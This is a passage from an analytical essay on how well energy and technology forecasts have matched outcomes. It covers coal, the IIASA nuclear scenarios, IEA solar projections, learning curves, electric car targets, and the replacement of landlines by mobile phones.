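Coal, like synthetic fibres in America after 1982, lost share while people used more of it. In 1965 people burned about 58 exajoules of coal, which was 37% of the world's commercial energy. (An exajoule is the energy in about 34 million tonnes of good coal.) In 2000 they burned about 99 exajoules, 70% more, but coal's share had fallen to 25% because total energy use had grown to about two and a half times its 1965 level. By 2024 coal use had reached about 165 exajoules.

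The forecast 10% share would have meant about 39 exajoules of coal in 2000, well below the 1965 level. The 15-point error corresponds to about 2 billion tonnes of coal in that year, a figure that would matter more to mine owners and climate scientists than the share.

Wood, charcoal and crop residues followed the same pattern over a longer period. Fossil fuels overtook them in the 1890s. According to Smil, the older fuels' share of energy use had fallen to about 10% by the early 2000s, yet people used roughly twice as much of them at the end of the twentieth century as at its start.

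### The reactors that were not built

Official forecasts of nuclear power missed by more than any of Marchetti's curves. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000. Smil puts the actual figure at 81.5 gigawatts and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* puts it at 98, both less than a tenth of the forecast. The official figures implied that capacity would grow by almost 700 gigawatts in the 1990s, but it fell slightly. Smil adds that Amory Lovins, a leading opponent of nuclear power, was also wrong by a factor of ten about how much renewable energy Americans would use by 2000.

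Marchetti's institute produced the most elaborate case for nuclear expansion. *Energy in a Finite World* (1981) reported seven years' work by more than 140 scientists under physicist Wolf Häfele. Its High and Low Scenarios covered seven world regions up to 2030 and used linked computer models of demand, supply and economic effects. The team concluded that the world had to move to large-scale solar power, synthetic fuels from coal, and fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use. In the Low Scenario, reactors in the United States and Canada generate 491 gigawatt-years of electricity in 2030, about 77% of the total, compared with about 100 gigawatt-years a year recently.

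In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) found that IIASA's computer models added very little to their inputs. He met electricity demand with the source assumed to be cheapest, up to its permitted rate of construction, then with the next cheapest, and so on. For a region that included Western Europe and Japan, this procedure reproduced the High Scenario's electricity supply exactly up to 2010. The IIASA team had in effect assumed the growth of breeder reactors by setting how fast companies could build them.

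Keepin also found that the breeders depended on a cost advantage of only 2%. In the model, their electricity cost $143 per kilowatt-year, against $136 from conventional reactors. In 2005 the conventional reactors ran out of cheap uranium and their cost rose to $146, so the model built breeders as fast as its limits allowed. Raising the assumed breeder cost by 2.5% would have removed the advantage. He also reported that nuclear power disappeared from North America by 2030 in the model if nuclear costs were raised by 16% and the limit on coal extraction by 7%.

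In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, Häfele and Rogner (1984) replied that Keepin had mistaken scenarios for forecasts. They argued that the models served to keep many assumptions consistent, and that any problem looks easy once solved. They also pointed out an error by Keepin, whose 7% increase applied to cumulative coal extraction, while his annual limit for 2030 was almost 40% higher than theirs. When they reran the model with a 16% rise in nuclear costs and a 7% rise in the annual coal limit, nuclear output in 2030 fell from 491 gigawatt-years to 160, not to zero. With Keepin's coal limit, it fell to 17.

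They were right about the coal, but their own rerun supports Keepin's main point. In it, a 16% change in a cost fifty years ahead, with slightly more coal, removed two-thirds of the nuclear output and nearly 90% of the output from breeder reactors. Nobody in 1981 could have known the relative costs of 2030 that accurately, so the study had no good grounds for calling its conclusions "robust".

In a later defence of the scenarios, Schrattenholzer (1992), who had been on the team, argued in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* that such scenarios should be judged by what happened, although Häfele and Rogner had said that they were not forecasts. He showed that the Low Scenario was close to actual energy use up to 1990 and to other forecasters' projections up to 2020. His figures for the scenario's world energy use in 2020 add up to 13.4 billion tonnes of oil equivalent.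 The world used about 13.3 billion in that year, when the pandemic cut demand, and about 13.9 billion in 2019.

Some of that accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. The scenario projected 3.0 billion tonnes for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, more than twice what those countries used in 2020, and 4.7 billion for the developing countries, which used about 7 billion, half of it in China. Schrattenholzer also set aside the High Scenario as outdated, which is easier to do once the outcome is known. The team had originally given even odds that demand would fall between the two scenarios, and demand ended up at the lower edge of that range.

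Schrattenholzer conceded that, by the standards of 1992, the Low Scenario's nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times too high. Actual nuclear output was barely higher in 2020 than in 2000. This was the study's biggest error, and it concerned the technology the study had recommended most strongly. He remarked that Marchetti's logistic model had contained a warning, because nuclear power was growing faster in the late 1960s and early 1970s than any earlier source had. The same institute thus had one model that overestimated gas and another that overestimated nuclear power, and each would have helped to correct the other.

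In *Unpacking uncertainty in the modelling process for energy policy making* (2021), Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues looked for the reasons in how the team had worked. They point to a broken link between the economic model and the demand model, so costs and resource limits did not feed back into demand. They also point to Häfele's early preference for large-scale nuclear technology and to a lack of outside scrutiny, which mattered because the European Commission used the scenarios in its energy policy. The bias towards nuclear power seems a better explanation than the missing feedback, since the Low Scenario got total demand nearly right without that feedback. Lo Piano and colleagues also repeat Keepin's 7% figure for coal, which Häfele and Rogner had corrected decades earlier.

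*Thirty-five years of long-run energy forecasting* (Hourcade and Nadaud, 2010) reviewed 116 scenarios and found that modellers' confidence in nuclear power had declined since 1970. Forecasts from growth curves also fell, but only as the data changed. According to International Futures' *Energy Forecasts*, Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka fitted a logistic model in 1996 that gave nuclear power about 30% of world energy by 2050, even after they had reduced its assumed economic advantages. Modis used the same kind of curve with data up to 2020 and forecast 4%.

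## Solar power and electric cars

Official forecasters overestimated nuclear power and, for about two decades, greatly underestimated solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil shock, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year that many governments and investors rely on. Its error is unusually easy to study because it has projected solar power repeatedly with much the same kind of model.

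### Flat lines from a rising start

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted these projections against the solar capacity actually added worldwide each year. The chart appears in *Creating Agent-Based Energy Transition Management Models That Can Uncover Profitable Pathways* (Hoekstra, Steinbuch and Verbong, 2017). Actual additions rise steeply. Each projection from 2002 to 2016 starts higher than the one before, at the latest actual figure, and then stays roughly level.

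The table below gives four examples. The figures come from Hoekstra and colleagues, the German broadcaster DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) in Unearthed, which the campaign group Greenpeace publishes.

| Projection by the IEA | What it implied | What happened | Source |
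|---|---|---|---|
| Outlooks of 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW | Unearthed |
| Outlook of 2010 | About 85 GW in total by the end of 2017 | 402 GW | DW |
| Joint study of 2017 | 1,800 GW in total in 2050 | Passed in 2024 | Hoekstra and colleagues |
| Outlook of 2018 | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 | pv magazine |

The 2010 outlook also projected 294 GW of solar capacity in 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world had passed that level by 2017, at least twelve years earlier than projected.

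If the same amount of solar capacity is added each year, total capacity grows in a straight line, so its percentage growth shrinks every year. The industry also needs no new factories. The 2017 projection required less than 50 GW of panels a year until 2050, although the world's factories could already make more than 75 GW a year.

The amount of solar capacity actually added is also uncertain. For 2025, the IEA estimates 605 GW (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026), the trade body SolarPower Europe estimates 664 GW (PV Tech, *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*), and the International Renewable Energy Agency estimates 511 GW (TaiyangNews, *Global Solar PV Additions Exceeded 510 GW In 2025*). Some counts measure the capacity of the panels, and others measure the smaller capacity of their grid connections. The highest and lowest estimates differ by about 150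 GW, which is more than the world added in all of 2017, but even the lowest is more than five times the 2018 projection.

### Why the line stayed flat

The agency's modellers made two assumptions that reinforced each other. One was that government policy drives solar power, so a scenario with roughly constant policy adds roughly the same capacity each year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* compared the scenarios in the 2017 and 2018 outlooks, which differed in how long support would last and how ambitious it would be. Compared with renewed support, strong climate policy about doubled yearly additions by 2040, and letting support expire cut them by a third to a half. Koomey concluded that policy was the main driver in the projections, and perhaps the only one.

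The other assumption was that costs would fall slowly. Makers of solar panels cut their costs as they gain experience, so if few panels are installed, costs stay high and few more are installed. The 2017 study put the cost of large solar plants at $1 a watt in 2030, a price American plants had reached in 2017. *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (24/7 Wall St., 2017) reports that Hoekstra found a much larger error in the 2004 outlook, whose cost for 2030 was about ten times the actual cost in 2016.

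Koomey argues that a forecast of constant annual solar additions conflicts with the well-known fall in panel costs, which have dropped by 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative output. If the world started from 400 GW and added 100 GW a year for twenty years, the total would reach 2,400 GW, or about 2.6 doublings, and the cost would fall by 44 to 52%. Buyers would probably want more panels each year at about half the price.

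Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, found that the IEA had predicted solar growth of 16 to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, against an actual average of 38%. Even Greenpeace, which had every reason to be optimistic, predicted too little growth. Over ten years, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by almost six, and growth of 38% by 25. Creutzig blames models that represented policy only as a single carbon price, which left out schemes such as Germany's guaranteed payments for solar electricity. The models also used cost estimates for the alternatives that he considers too low.

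Commercial forecasters did little better. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that solar installations would peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024. The industry was soon installing about 135 GW a year.

### "Not a forecast"

The IEA says critics have misread its work. In the questions and answers that accompanied its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it stated that none of its scenarios is a forecast. Its main scenario shows where existing and announced policies lead, and its staff "do not play a guessing game" about future ones. Governments, above all China's, later adopted stronger policies, which changed the path of solar power.

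The reply is partly persuasive, because nobody could have deduced from the laws of 2008 how much China would expand solar power. China's solar target for 2020 rose from 1.8 GW in 2008 to 105 GW at the end of 2016, and the country accounted for three-quarters of the world's growth in solar installations over the five years to 2017.

But governments also cut their support, Spain and Germany after 2010 and China in 2018, and the errors were still always in the same direction. Policy also depends on cost, since a government can afford a much higher target once panels are cheap. A model that holds policy fixed while costs fall therefore leaves out part of the effect of falling costs.

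The agency also publishes five-year outlooks for renewables, which its spokesman pointed DW to. It does call these forecasts, so they allow a cleaner test. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) found that the forecast growth for all renewables was 76% higher in December 2022 than two years earlier. The agency attributed the latest increase largely to policies that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That explains part of the revision, but the earlier forecasts had also been too low.

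The best evidence is the IEA's own argument against extrapolation, *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, published after its 2018 outlook. The agency noted that yearly additions had grown by 27% a year, to 97 GW in 2017, and that at this pace they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. It considered this implausible because the policy goals of the leading markets required only about 70 GW a year, and warned that the market "may stagnate or decline".

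If annual additions had kept growing by 27% a year, they would have reached 656 GW in 2025. The agency counted 605 GW, so the extrapolation it rejected was 8% too high. Assuming constant additions from 2017 gave a figure that was too low by a factor of six. The extrapolation was much less accurate for 2020, when the world added only about 140 GW. It will probably also be far off for 2030, because additions would have to grow by 28% a year to reach the extrapolated 2,100 GW, and they grew by only about 12% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

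The agency is again projecting that annual solar additions will stay flat. Its 2025 outlook projects average additions of 540 GW a year up to 2035, pv magazine reports, which is less than the world installed in 2025. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) describes the agency's new five-year forecast, which projects 3.6 TW of additions between 2026 and 2031. That is 600 GW a year if both end years count, almost exactly the 2025 level.

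The agency's latest forecast of flat solar additions could be right. China installed nearly 370 GW of the 2025 total, but its developers rushed to finish projects before competitive auctions replaced fixed tariffs in June, then slowed down. American additions fell. The agency's previous flat forecasts were wrong, but that alone can't show whether this one is, because all growth levels off eventually and the record doesn't yet include a case in which solar's did.

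The agency's models seem to work well for quantities that change slowly. Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland compared all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with events and reported in pv magazine that projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate. Like the IIASA scenarios of 1981, the outlooks predicted the total well but its breakdown badly. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke uses the Lopez study to argue that a scenario must be plausible to be useful, even if it is not a forecast. He notes that the agency's scenarios for meeting climate goals have also had too little solar power and too much nuclear power.

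### How predictable the cost was

Forecasters did have a better tool for the cost of solar panels than the agency's assumptions. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of aircraft fell by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubled. If c is the cost of one unit and x is the number of units ever made, Wright's law is

c = a · x^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Creutzig estimates that the cost of solar panels falls by about 23% per doubling, so 2^(−w) is about 0.77 and w is about 0.38.

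The alternative is a generalised form of Moore's law, after the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In this version the cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever the output:

c = b · e^(−rt)

The two laws are equivalent if cumulative output grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), cost under Wright's law falls as e^(−wgt), so r = wg. Panels have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, so r is about 0.105. With w at 0.38, cumulative output must have grown by about 32% a year, doubling every two and a half years.

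In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these laws and four others with hindcasts on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, using every possible starting year. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, so the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

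Using data up to 2009, they also forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They put the cost for industrial-scale plants at about two-thirds of the household cost, which implies about 4 cents and a range of 2 to 8. New large plants worldwide averaged close to 6 cents in 2020, above the implied 4 cents but well inside the range.

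Such ranges matter more than the central figure, and later work gave them a firmer basis. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: it changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on n years of changes, is then

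K² (τ + τ²/n)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having estimated the trend on limited data. With five years of data, the bracket is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error roughly triples. With twenty years of data, the twenty-year figure falls from 100 to 40. Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies, and errors of the predicted size appeared once they allowed for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next.

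Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price of solar panels in 2030 would be at least as high as the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt. If the price had kept falling by 10% a year, it would have reached about 23 cents in 2025. Panels actually sold for around 10 cents, so a forecaster who trusted the trend would have predicted too small a fall. Farmer and Lafond found no long-term trend in the price of coal over 150 years, and the cost of nuclear electricity in America had risen two- or threefold.

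In 2021, Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared expert forecasts of energy technology costs with forecasts from two models, Wright's law and Moore's law. They took experts' probability ranges for 2019 costs from earlier surveys and generated ranges from the models using data available beforehand. The actual costs were within the models' ranges much more often than within the experts'. But both experts and models underestimated the decline in costs for almost all the technologies.

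Published scenarios have the same fault. *The future arrived early* (pv magazine, 2025) summarises a review of 40 studies, containing 150 long-term scenarios, by researchers from New Zealand, Germany, Finland and the International Renewable Energy Agency. Most of the studies projected that large solar plants would cost $160 to $630 per kilowatt in 2050. The world average is already about $500, so the upper part of that range is out of date. The reviewers found that modellers had used reasonable rates of cost decline per doubling of cumulative capacity but assumed too few doublings.

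Some of the reviewers work at LUT University, which has long argued for energy systems based almost entirely on renewables. The university's 2017 and 2019 scenarios overestimated solar capacity in 2025, projecting about 3,500 GW when the actual total was about 2,800 GW. This error is far smaller than any in the table above.

### From a cost to a date

Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative output, so forecasting when a cost will be reached also requires forecasting how fast output will grow, which the IEA got wrong. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) extended the error ranges to Wright's law using 51 products, but they assumed in their tests that future production was known. They also warn that cause can run both ways, since falling prices raise production. A forecaster who uses the law to predict demand, and demand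 to predict cost, can easily end up with a circular argument.

Moore's law predicts cost from time alone, but a modest error in the predicted cost can mean a large error in the predicted date. Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would fall from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 2 cents in 2030, or about 10% a year. At that rate, if the cost is twice as high as expected, solar reaches any fixed target, such as the price of electricity from coal, more than six years late. Their range of 3 to 12 cents for 2020 therefore implies a range of about thirteen years in when solar would reach the target.

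Solar power does not displace coal as soon as it becomes cheaper. On this point, the IEA's case against extrapolation is stronger than its numbers. All the solar panels in a region produce electricity at the same hours, so each additional panel is worth less than the one before. The agency calculated that new solar plants in India would be cheaper than new coal plants by 2025 but, without storage, would become less competitive again after 2030 when the value of their electricity was included. Cheaper batteries have since weakened that argument but not eliminated it. Existing power stations are also harder to compete with than new ones, because their owners have already paid for them.

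The agency offered wind power as a precedent. In 2017, electricity from new onshore wind farms was about 30% cheaper than from large solar plants, yet wind additions fell to 44 GW, from a record 65 GW in 2015. Margarine similarly lost ground to butter despite its lower price. Wind additions recovered to about 160 GW in 2025.

Solar power now generates just over 8% of the world's electricity, up from almost nothing in 2010. Most of this growth has met new demand rather than replaced coal plants, and the world burned more coal in 2024 than ever before. Someone who had perfectly forecast the cost of solar panels in 2010 could still have been wrong about how much coal the world would burn.

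### Low forecasts and high targets for electric cars

Batteries have followed a similar path to solar panels, falling in cost by about 90% since 2010. Forecasts for electric cars from oil producers and official energy agencies were mostly too low, while those from carmakers and politicians were often too high. The table covers plug-in cars, meaning battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. Only Volkswagen's target excluded plug-in hybrids.

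| Forecast or target | Level and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US Energy Information Administration, 2014 | About 2% of American sales in 2040 | Passed by 2020 |
| OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, 2015 | 46 million on the world's roads in 2040 | Passed in 2024 |
| IEA, 2020 | 10% of world vehicle sales in 2025 | About 25% of car sales |
| Chinese government, 2020 | About 20% of sales in 2025 | Passed in 2022 |
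| President Obama, 2011 | 1 million on American roads by 2015 | About 400,000; reached in 2018 |
| Carlos Ghosn, then head of Renault and Nissan | 10% of world sales in 2020 | About 4% |
| Volkswagen, 2016 | 20–25% of the group's sales in 2025 | 11% |

A year later, OPEC raised its forecast for 2040 to 266 million electric cars, so its first forecast was an early guess about a tiny market, like the solar projections of 2002. The IEA's forecast for 2025 is harder to excuse, because the agency published it five years ahead, when the world already had several million electric cars.

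Carmakers set their boldest targets for electric cars in 2021. Volvo Cars announced that it would sell only battery-electric cars by 2030, and Ford made the same promise for its passenger cars in Europe. Mercedes-Benz planned to be ready to go all-electric by the end of the decade "where market conditions allow", and General Motors aspired to sell only zero-emission cars and light trucks by 2035. Volvo gave up its target in September 2024 and now aims for 90 to 100% of its sales in 2030 to be "electrified" cars, which include plug-in hybrids. Ford's managers called their company's target too ambitious. Mercedes-Benz now expects electrified cars to make up at most half of its sales by about 2030, and General Motors has written off more than $7 billion on electric cars.

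Whether these targets were forecasts is debatable, as in the IEA's case. A company's target is partly a plan, which the company can help to fulfil, and partly a signal to investors and regulators. But the targets led to factories and supply contracts. A rough calculation would have shown how fast the market had to change to meet them. Battery-electric cars had about 19% of sales in Europe in 2025. For them to reach 90% by 2030, the ratio of their sales to those of other cars would have to grow at k = 0.73 a year in the Fisher–Pry model, compared with 0.26 in Europe since 2020. Only a few markets have ever grown that fast, and the largest is China.

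### One technology, three curves

The next table shows a Fisher–Pry curve for each market, fitted to the plug-in share of new car sales in 2020 and 2023 with a ceiling of 100% and extended to 2025. Europe here means the European Union, Britain, Norway, Iceland and Switzerland.

| Market | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 on the curve | 2025 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.8% | 36% | 71% | 54% |
| Europe | 11.4% | 23.4% | 35% | 29% |
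| United States | 2.2% | 9.5% | 23% | Just under 10% |

China overtook Europe in electric car adoption between 2020 and 2023, though Europe had been so far ahead in 2020 that a forecaster would naturally have expected others to follow it. The American curve was steeper than the European one from 2020 to 2023, with an implied takeover time of under nine years, but growth then stopped. All three curves overshoot actual adoption after only two years.

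Price explains much of China's lead. The IEA estimates that about two-thirds of the battery-electric cars sold there in 2024 cost less than a comparable petrol car, even without subsidy. In Germany the average battery-electric car cost about 20% more than a petrol one, and in the United States about 30% more. The Chinese government built that price advantage by subsidising makers and buyers for years, and several big cities made it much easier to register an electric car than a petrol one. Americans could not buy the cheap Chinese models, because the United States put a 100% tariff on them in 2024.

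The effect of policy is clearest where a government changed it suddenly. Germany ended its purchase grant in December 2023 with a few days' notice, and the battery-electric share of sales fell from 18.4% that year to 13.5% in 2024. It recovered to 19.1% in 2025 as stricter European emission limits pushed carmakers to offer cheaper models. In the United States, a tax credit of up to $7,500 expired at the end of September 2025. Buyers hurried to use it, so the battery-electric share reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter and dropped to 5.8% in the fourth. Forecasts starting from these two quarters would have differed greatly.

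Norway has gone furthest in switching to electric cars. In 2017 its parliament set a goal that all new cars should be zero-emission by 2025, and in 2025 battery-electric cars made up about 96% of sales. The goal was at least as ambitious as Volvo's or Ford's, but the government could also tax petrol cars heavily and exempt electric ones, while a carmaker cannot change the price of its rivals' cars.

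*The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American research group, says that forecasts of electric car adoption have consistently been too optimistic. This is true of carmakers' targets and recent projections for the United States, but not of China or of the official forecasts of 2014 to 2020, which were too low.

The IEA's latest revisions show how much a projected curve can depend on policy. According to IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* (2025), the agency's main scenario has 60% fewer electric cars on American roads in 2035 than it did a year earlier, because the Trump administration has since withdrawn support. Worldwide, the Institute for Energy Research reports, electric cars exceed 50% of sales by 2035 if governments also carry out the policies they have proposed, but level off at around 40% if only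 existing policies continue. The two scenarios differ by at least ten percentage points even though they assume the same cars and very similar batteries.

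## Mobile phones and landlines

Mobile phones have almost finished replacing landlines in the United States. By 2024, 79% of American adults lived in homes with only mobile phones, and fewer than 1% relied on landlines alone, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research institute that favours lighter regulation. The best-known forecast of this substitution dates from about the time mobile service began, when there were few or no customers to count. Later forecasters had years of data on the telephone network and used the Fisher–Pry model.

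### 900,000 subscribers

In a popular story about bad forecasting, consultants told AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, that only about 900,000 people would have mobile phones in 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* attributes the forecast to the consultancy McKinsey, dates it to 1980 and applies the number to the United States. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* also names McKinsey but applies the number to the whole world. The earliest account, by Sisodia, a business professor writing in the mid-1990s, attributes the forecast to AT&T's own Bell Laboratories and dates it to about ten years before he wrote. None of the three cites an original document, so the forecast's author, date and exact terms remain unknown.

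The two McKinsey versions also attribute AT&T's withdrawal from the mobile business to the forecast. That is doubtful, because the break-up of AT&T in 1984 gave its cellular licences to the new regional telephone companies. A low forecast may have made AT&T more willing to give them up. AT&T returned to the business in 1994 by buying McCaw Cellular for about $11.5 billion.

The United States had about 109 million mobile subscribers in 2000, roughly 120 times the forecast of about 900,000. If the forecast was for the world, it was too low by a factor of about 800. RCR Wireless reports that American service started in October 1983 and had a million subscribers less than four years later, so the market passed the level forecast for 2000 about thirteen years early.

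*So What?* lists the reasons for the forecast as bulky handsets, poor batteries and patchy coverage. These were fair descriptions of the early phones. The first handheld model sold in America cost about $4,000 and weighed nearly 800 grams. Forecasters were wrong to treat these faults as permanent. Each of them shrank as the market grew. Subscribers' payments financed new masts, for example, and better coverage attracted more subscribers. According to RCR Wireless, the industry went from a few hundred cell sites to 60,000 in about fifteen years. Prepaid phones later brought in people who could not get or did not want a contract. The IEA's solar projections contained a similar error.

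Forecasters also misjudged who the customers would be. *Telecommunications Modernization* (Lawton 1988), a study for American state regulators, described a forecast of telephony in 2000 that treated the cellular phone as a tool for business people. According to the forecast, its spread would depend partly on whether business people needed the information on their desks and could handle calls away from their office staff. More than a million Americans already had a mobile phone when the study appeared.

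A forecast based on ten years of sales would have been much more accurate. The number of subscribers grew from 1 million in 1987 to 13 million in 1993. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of one subscription for each of about 280 million Americans, gives nearly 150 million subscribers at the end of 2000. That is about a third too high, a much smaller error than a factor of 120. But the ceiling was too low, since Americans had 391 million mobile subscriptions in 2024, more than one each.

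### Forecasts for writing off equipment

The forecasts with specific dates for the fixed network come mostly from Technology Futures, a consultancy in Austin, Texas. In the mid-1980s, Ralph Lenz and Lawrence Vanston of the firm used the Fisher–Pry model to forecast how fast telephone companies would replace their equipment. The companies had a financial interest in these forecasts because regulators let them recover the cost of equipment from customers over its expected life. A $1,000 switch added $50 a year to the bill if the regulator assumed a life of twenty years, and $100 if it assumed ten. Companies that expected competition wanted to recover the money while they still had a monopoly. Long-distance companies, which already faced competitors, had recently written off large sums, including $3.2 billion at AT&T, partly because of modernisation.

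Forecasts of rapid obsolescence therefore helped the companies' case, and the companies paid for such forecasts. AT&T, Bell Canada, BellSouth, Qwest and Verizon sponsored the study that Technology Futures (2006) announced in March of that year. The table compares four of the firm's forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-controlled switches replace 99% of electromechanical ones in 1993–95 | 1987 | 99% in early 1994 |
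| Digital switches replace 99% of analogue ones by 1997 | 1987 | 87% in 1997, 98.7% in 2007 |
| Established companies' landlines fall to 71 million by 2010 | 2006 | 94.7 million |
| Move from copper and circuit switches to fibre and packet switches largely complete in 2015–20 | 2006 | 12.5 million copper customers left in 2024 |

Switches are the machines in telephone exchanges that connect one line to another. Electromechanical switches did this with moving parts. From the 1960s, companies replaced them with computer-controlled switches, at first analogue and later digital. Kraushaar's *Infrastructure of the Local Operating Companies Aggregated to the Holding Company Level*, compiled for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), covers the large companies that served over 90% of American lines. Electromechanical switches still served 2.7% of these lines in 1991, 1.0% in 1993 and 0.4%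 in 1995, so the forecast was right about both the ceiling and the date.

Lenz and Vanston had a lot of data for that forecast. In one region whose data Lawton reproduces, computer-controlled switches served 1.7% of lines in 1969, 15% in 1974 and 81% in 1985, and the fitted curve reached 99% in 1995. Lawton remarked that a forecast from the first five years might have put that date much earlier. A curve through the 1969 and 1974 figures reaches 99% in 1987, eight years earlier than the curve fitted to data up to 1985. The later forecast had to predict only the last fifth of the substitution.

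The forecast that digital switches would serve 99% of lines in 1997 was at least ten years early. The FCC's *Infrastructure* report puts them at 87% of lines in 1997, 95% in 2000 and 98.5% in 2004, and they had reached only 98.7% by 2007, according to the FCC. Between 1991 and 1997, the ratio of digital to other lines grew by about 34% a year, but it would have had to more than double every year to meet the forecast.

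Lawton had pointed out a possible cause. After the break-up of AT&T, regulators required local companies to give customers equal access to competing long-distance carriers, and Kraushaar reports that many companies installed digital switches to comply. Lawton warned that a curve fitted to such years would overstate the normal speed because it included a temporary push. Analogue computer-controlled switches were also fairly new and worked well, so companies had less reason to scrap them than the mechanical ones.

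The 64 analogue switches that remained in 2007 were large. They served about 1.4 million lines, or nearly 22,000 each, while the average digital switch served about 9,000. Almost all the analogue switches belonged to companies that had merged into AT&T. Lawton doubted forecasts of the last part of a substitution because Fisher–Pry curves are least reliable below 10% and above 90%. An old technology can also keep a niche once its price has fallen far enough.

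Technology Futures' *Technology & Telecom Reports Archive* calls its switching forecasts from 1986 to 1997 "remarkably accurate". That is fair for electromechanical switches but much too generous for the 1987 digital forecast, although that forecast did get the direction right.

Even the accurate forecast may have come true partly because it influenced the outcome. Lawton noted that a regulated monopoly does not lose customers to a rival if it replaces equipment too early or too late. It can therefore adopt the forecast as its plan, and the model then appears correct because the company chose to follow it. Lawton compared this with electric utilities that had relied on demand forecasts and built too many nuclear plants. He advised regulators to ask for a range of outcomes and for evidence that the years used to fit a curve were typical.

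### Copper cable and lost lines

GTE's Florida company applied the method to cable. In 1987 its managers expected most of the outside equipment they installed that year to be out of service by the late 1990s, and all of it by 2009, mainly because glass fibre would replace copper. Ray Hodges, who presented the plan, later joined Technology Futures after 25 years at GTE and wrote several of its reports with Vanston.

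Between exchanges, fibre did replace copper quickly. In Kraushaar's figures, fibre's share of the large companies' high-capacity links grew from 65% in 1991 to 89% in 1995. Between the exchange and the customer, fibre replaced little copper for another decade. In 2007 the large companies still had about 248 million pairs of copper wires ending in their exchanges, against 3.9 million fibre strands. These numbers exaggerate copper's lead, because one fibre can serve many customers. The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2011) gives a cleaner comparison by counting lines. Of the established companies' 94.7 million switched lines in December 2010, about 95% ran over copper and 5% over fibre to the building.

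A forecast that did not separate fibre between exchanges from fibre to homes would be right for one part of the network and wrong for the other. Fibre between exchanges carried the calls of thousands of people, so it paid for itself quickly. The last stretch of cable served one home, and to replace it a company had to dig up a street for a customer who might not pay any more.

By 2006 Technology Futures was forecasting that customers would leave the network altogether. It expected the established companies' ordinary lines to fall from 187 million in 2000 to 71 million in 2010. The actual 2010 figure was 24 million higher, or about 29 million higher counting the lines that these companies sold through competitors. But the established companies must have dropped below 71 million by about 2014, only a few years late, because all American companies together had nearly 73 million switched lines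 that year, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Legacy Copper Mandates in a Fiber World* (2026).

According to TMCnet, the same study predicted that the move to fibre and packet switches, which handle calls as internet data, would be largely complete between 2015 and 2020, and probably not much before. Copper connections fell from nearly 66 million in 2014 to 12.5 million in 2024. At a constant percentage rate of decline, about 24 million would have remained in 2020, so the predicted date was somewhat early. "Largely complete" is also vague enough to make the prediction hard to prove wrong. Many of the customers who gave up copper switched to mobile phones or a cable company rather than to their telephone company's fibre.

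### Homes with only a mobile phone

The best record of households giving up landlines comes from a health survey by the US National Center for Health Statistics, which asks about telephones because pollsters who call only landlines miss everyone without one. Blumberg and Luke reported in *Wireless Substitution* that one home in eight had no landline in the first half of 2006, and that 84% of those homes had a mobile phone. About 10.5% of homes were therefore wireless-only, up from 3.2% in the first half of 2003.

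A Fisher–Pry curve through these two points has k = 0.42 a year and a takeover time of 10.4 years. It predicts that half of American homes would be wireless-only in spring 2011 and 90% in 2016. infoDOCKET (2017) reports that wireless-only homes first became a majority in the second half of 2016, at 50.8%. The predicted halfway date was more than five years too early.

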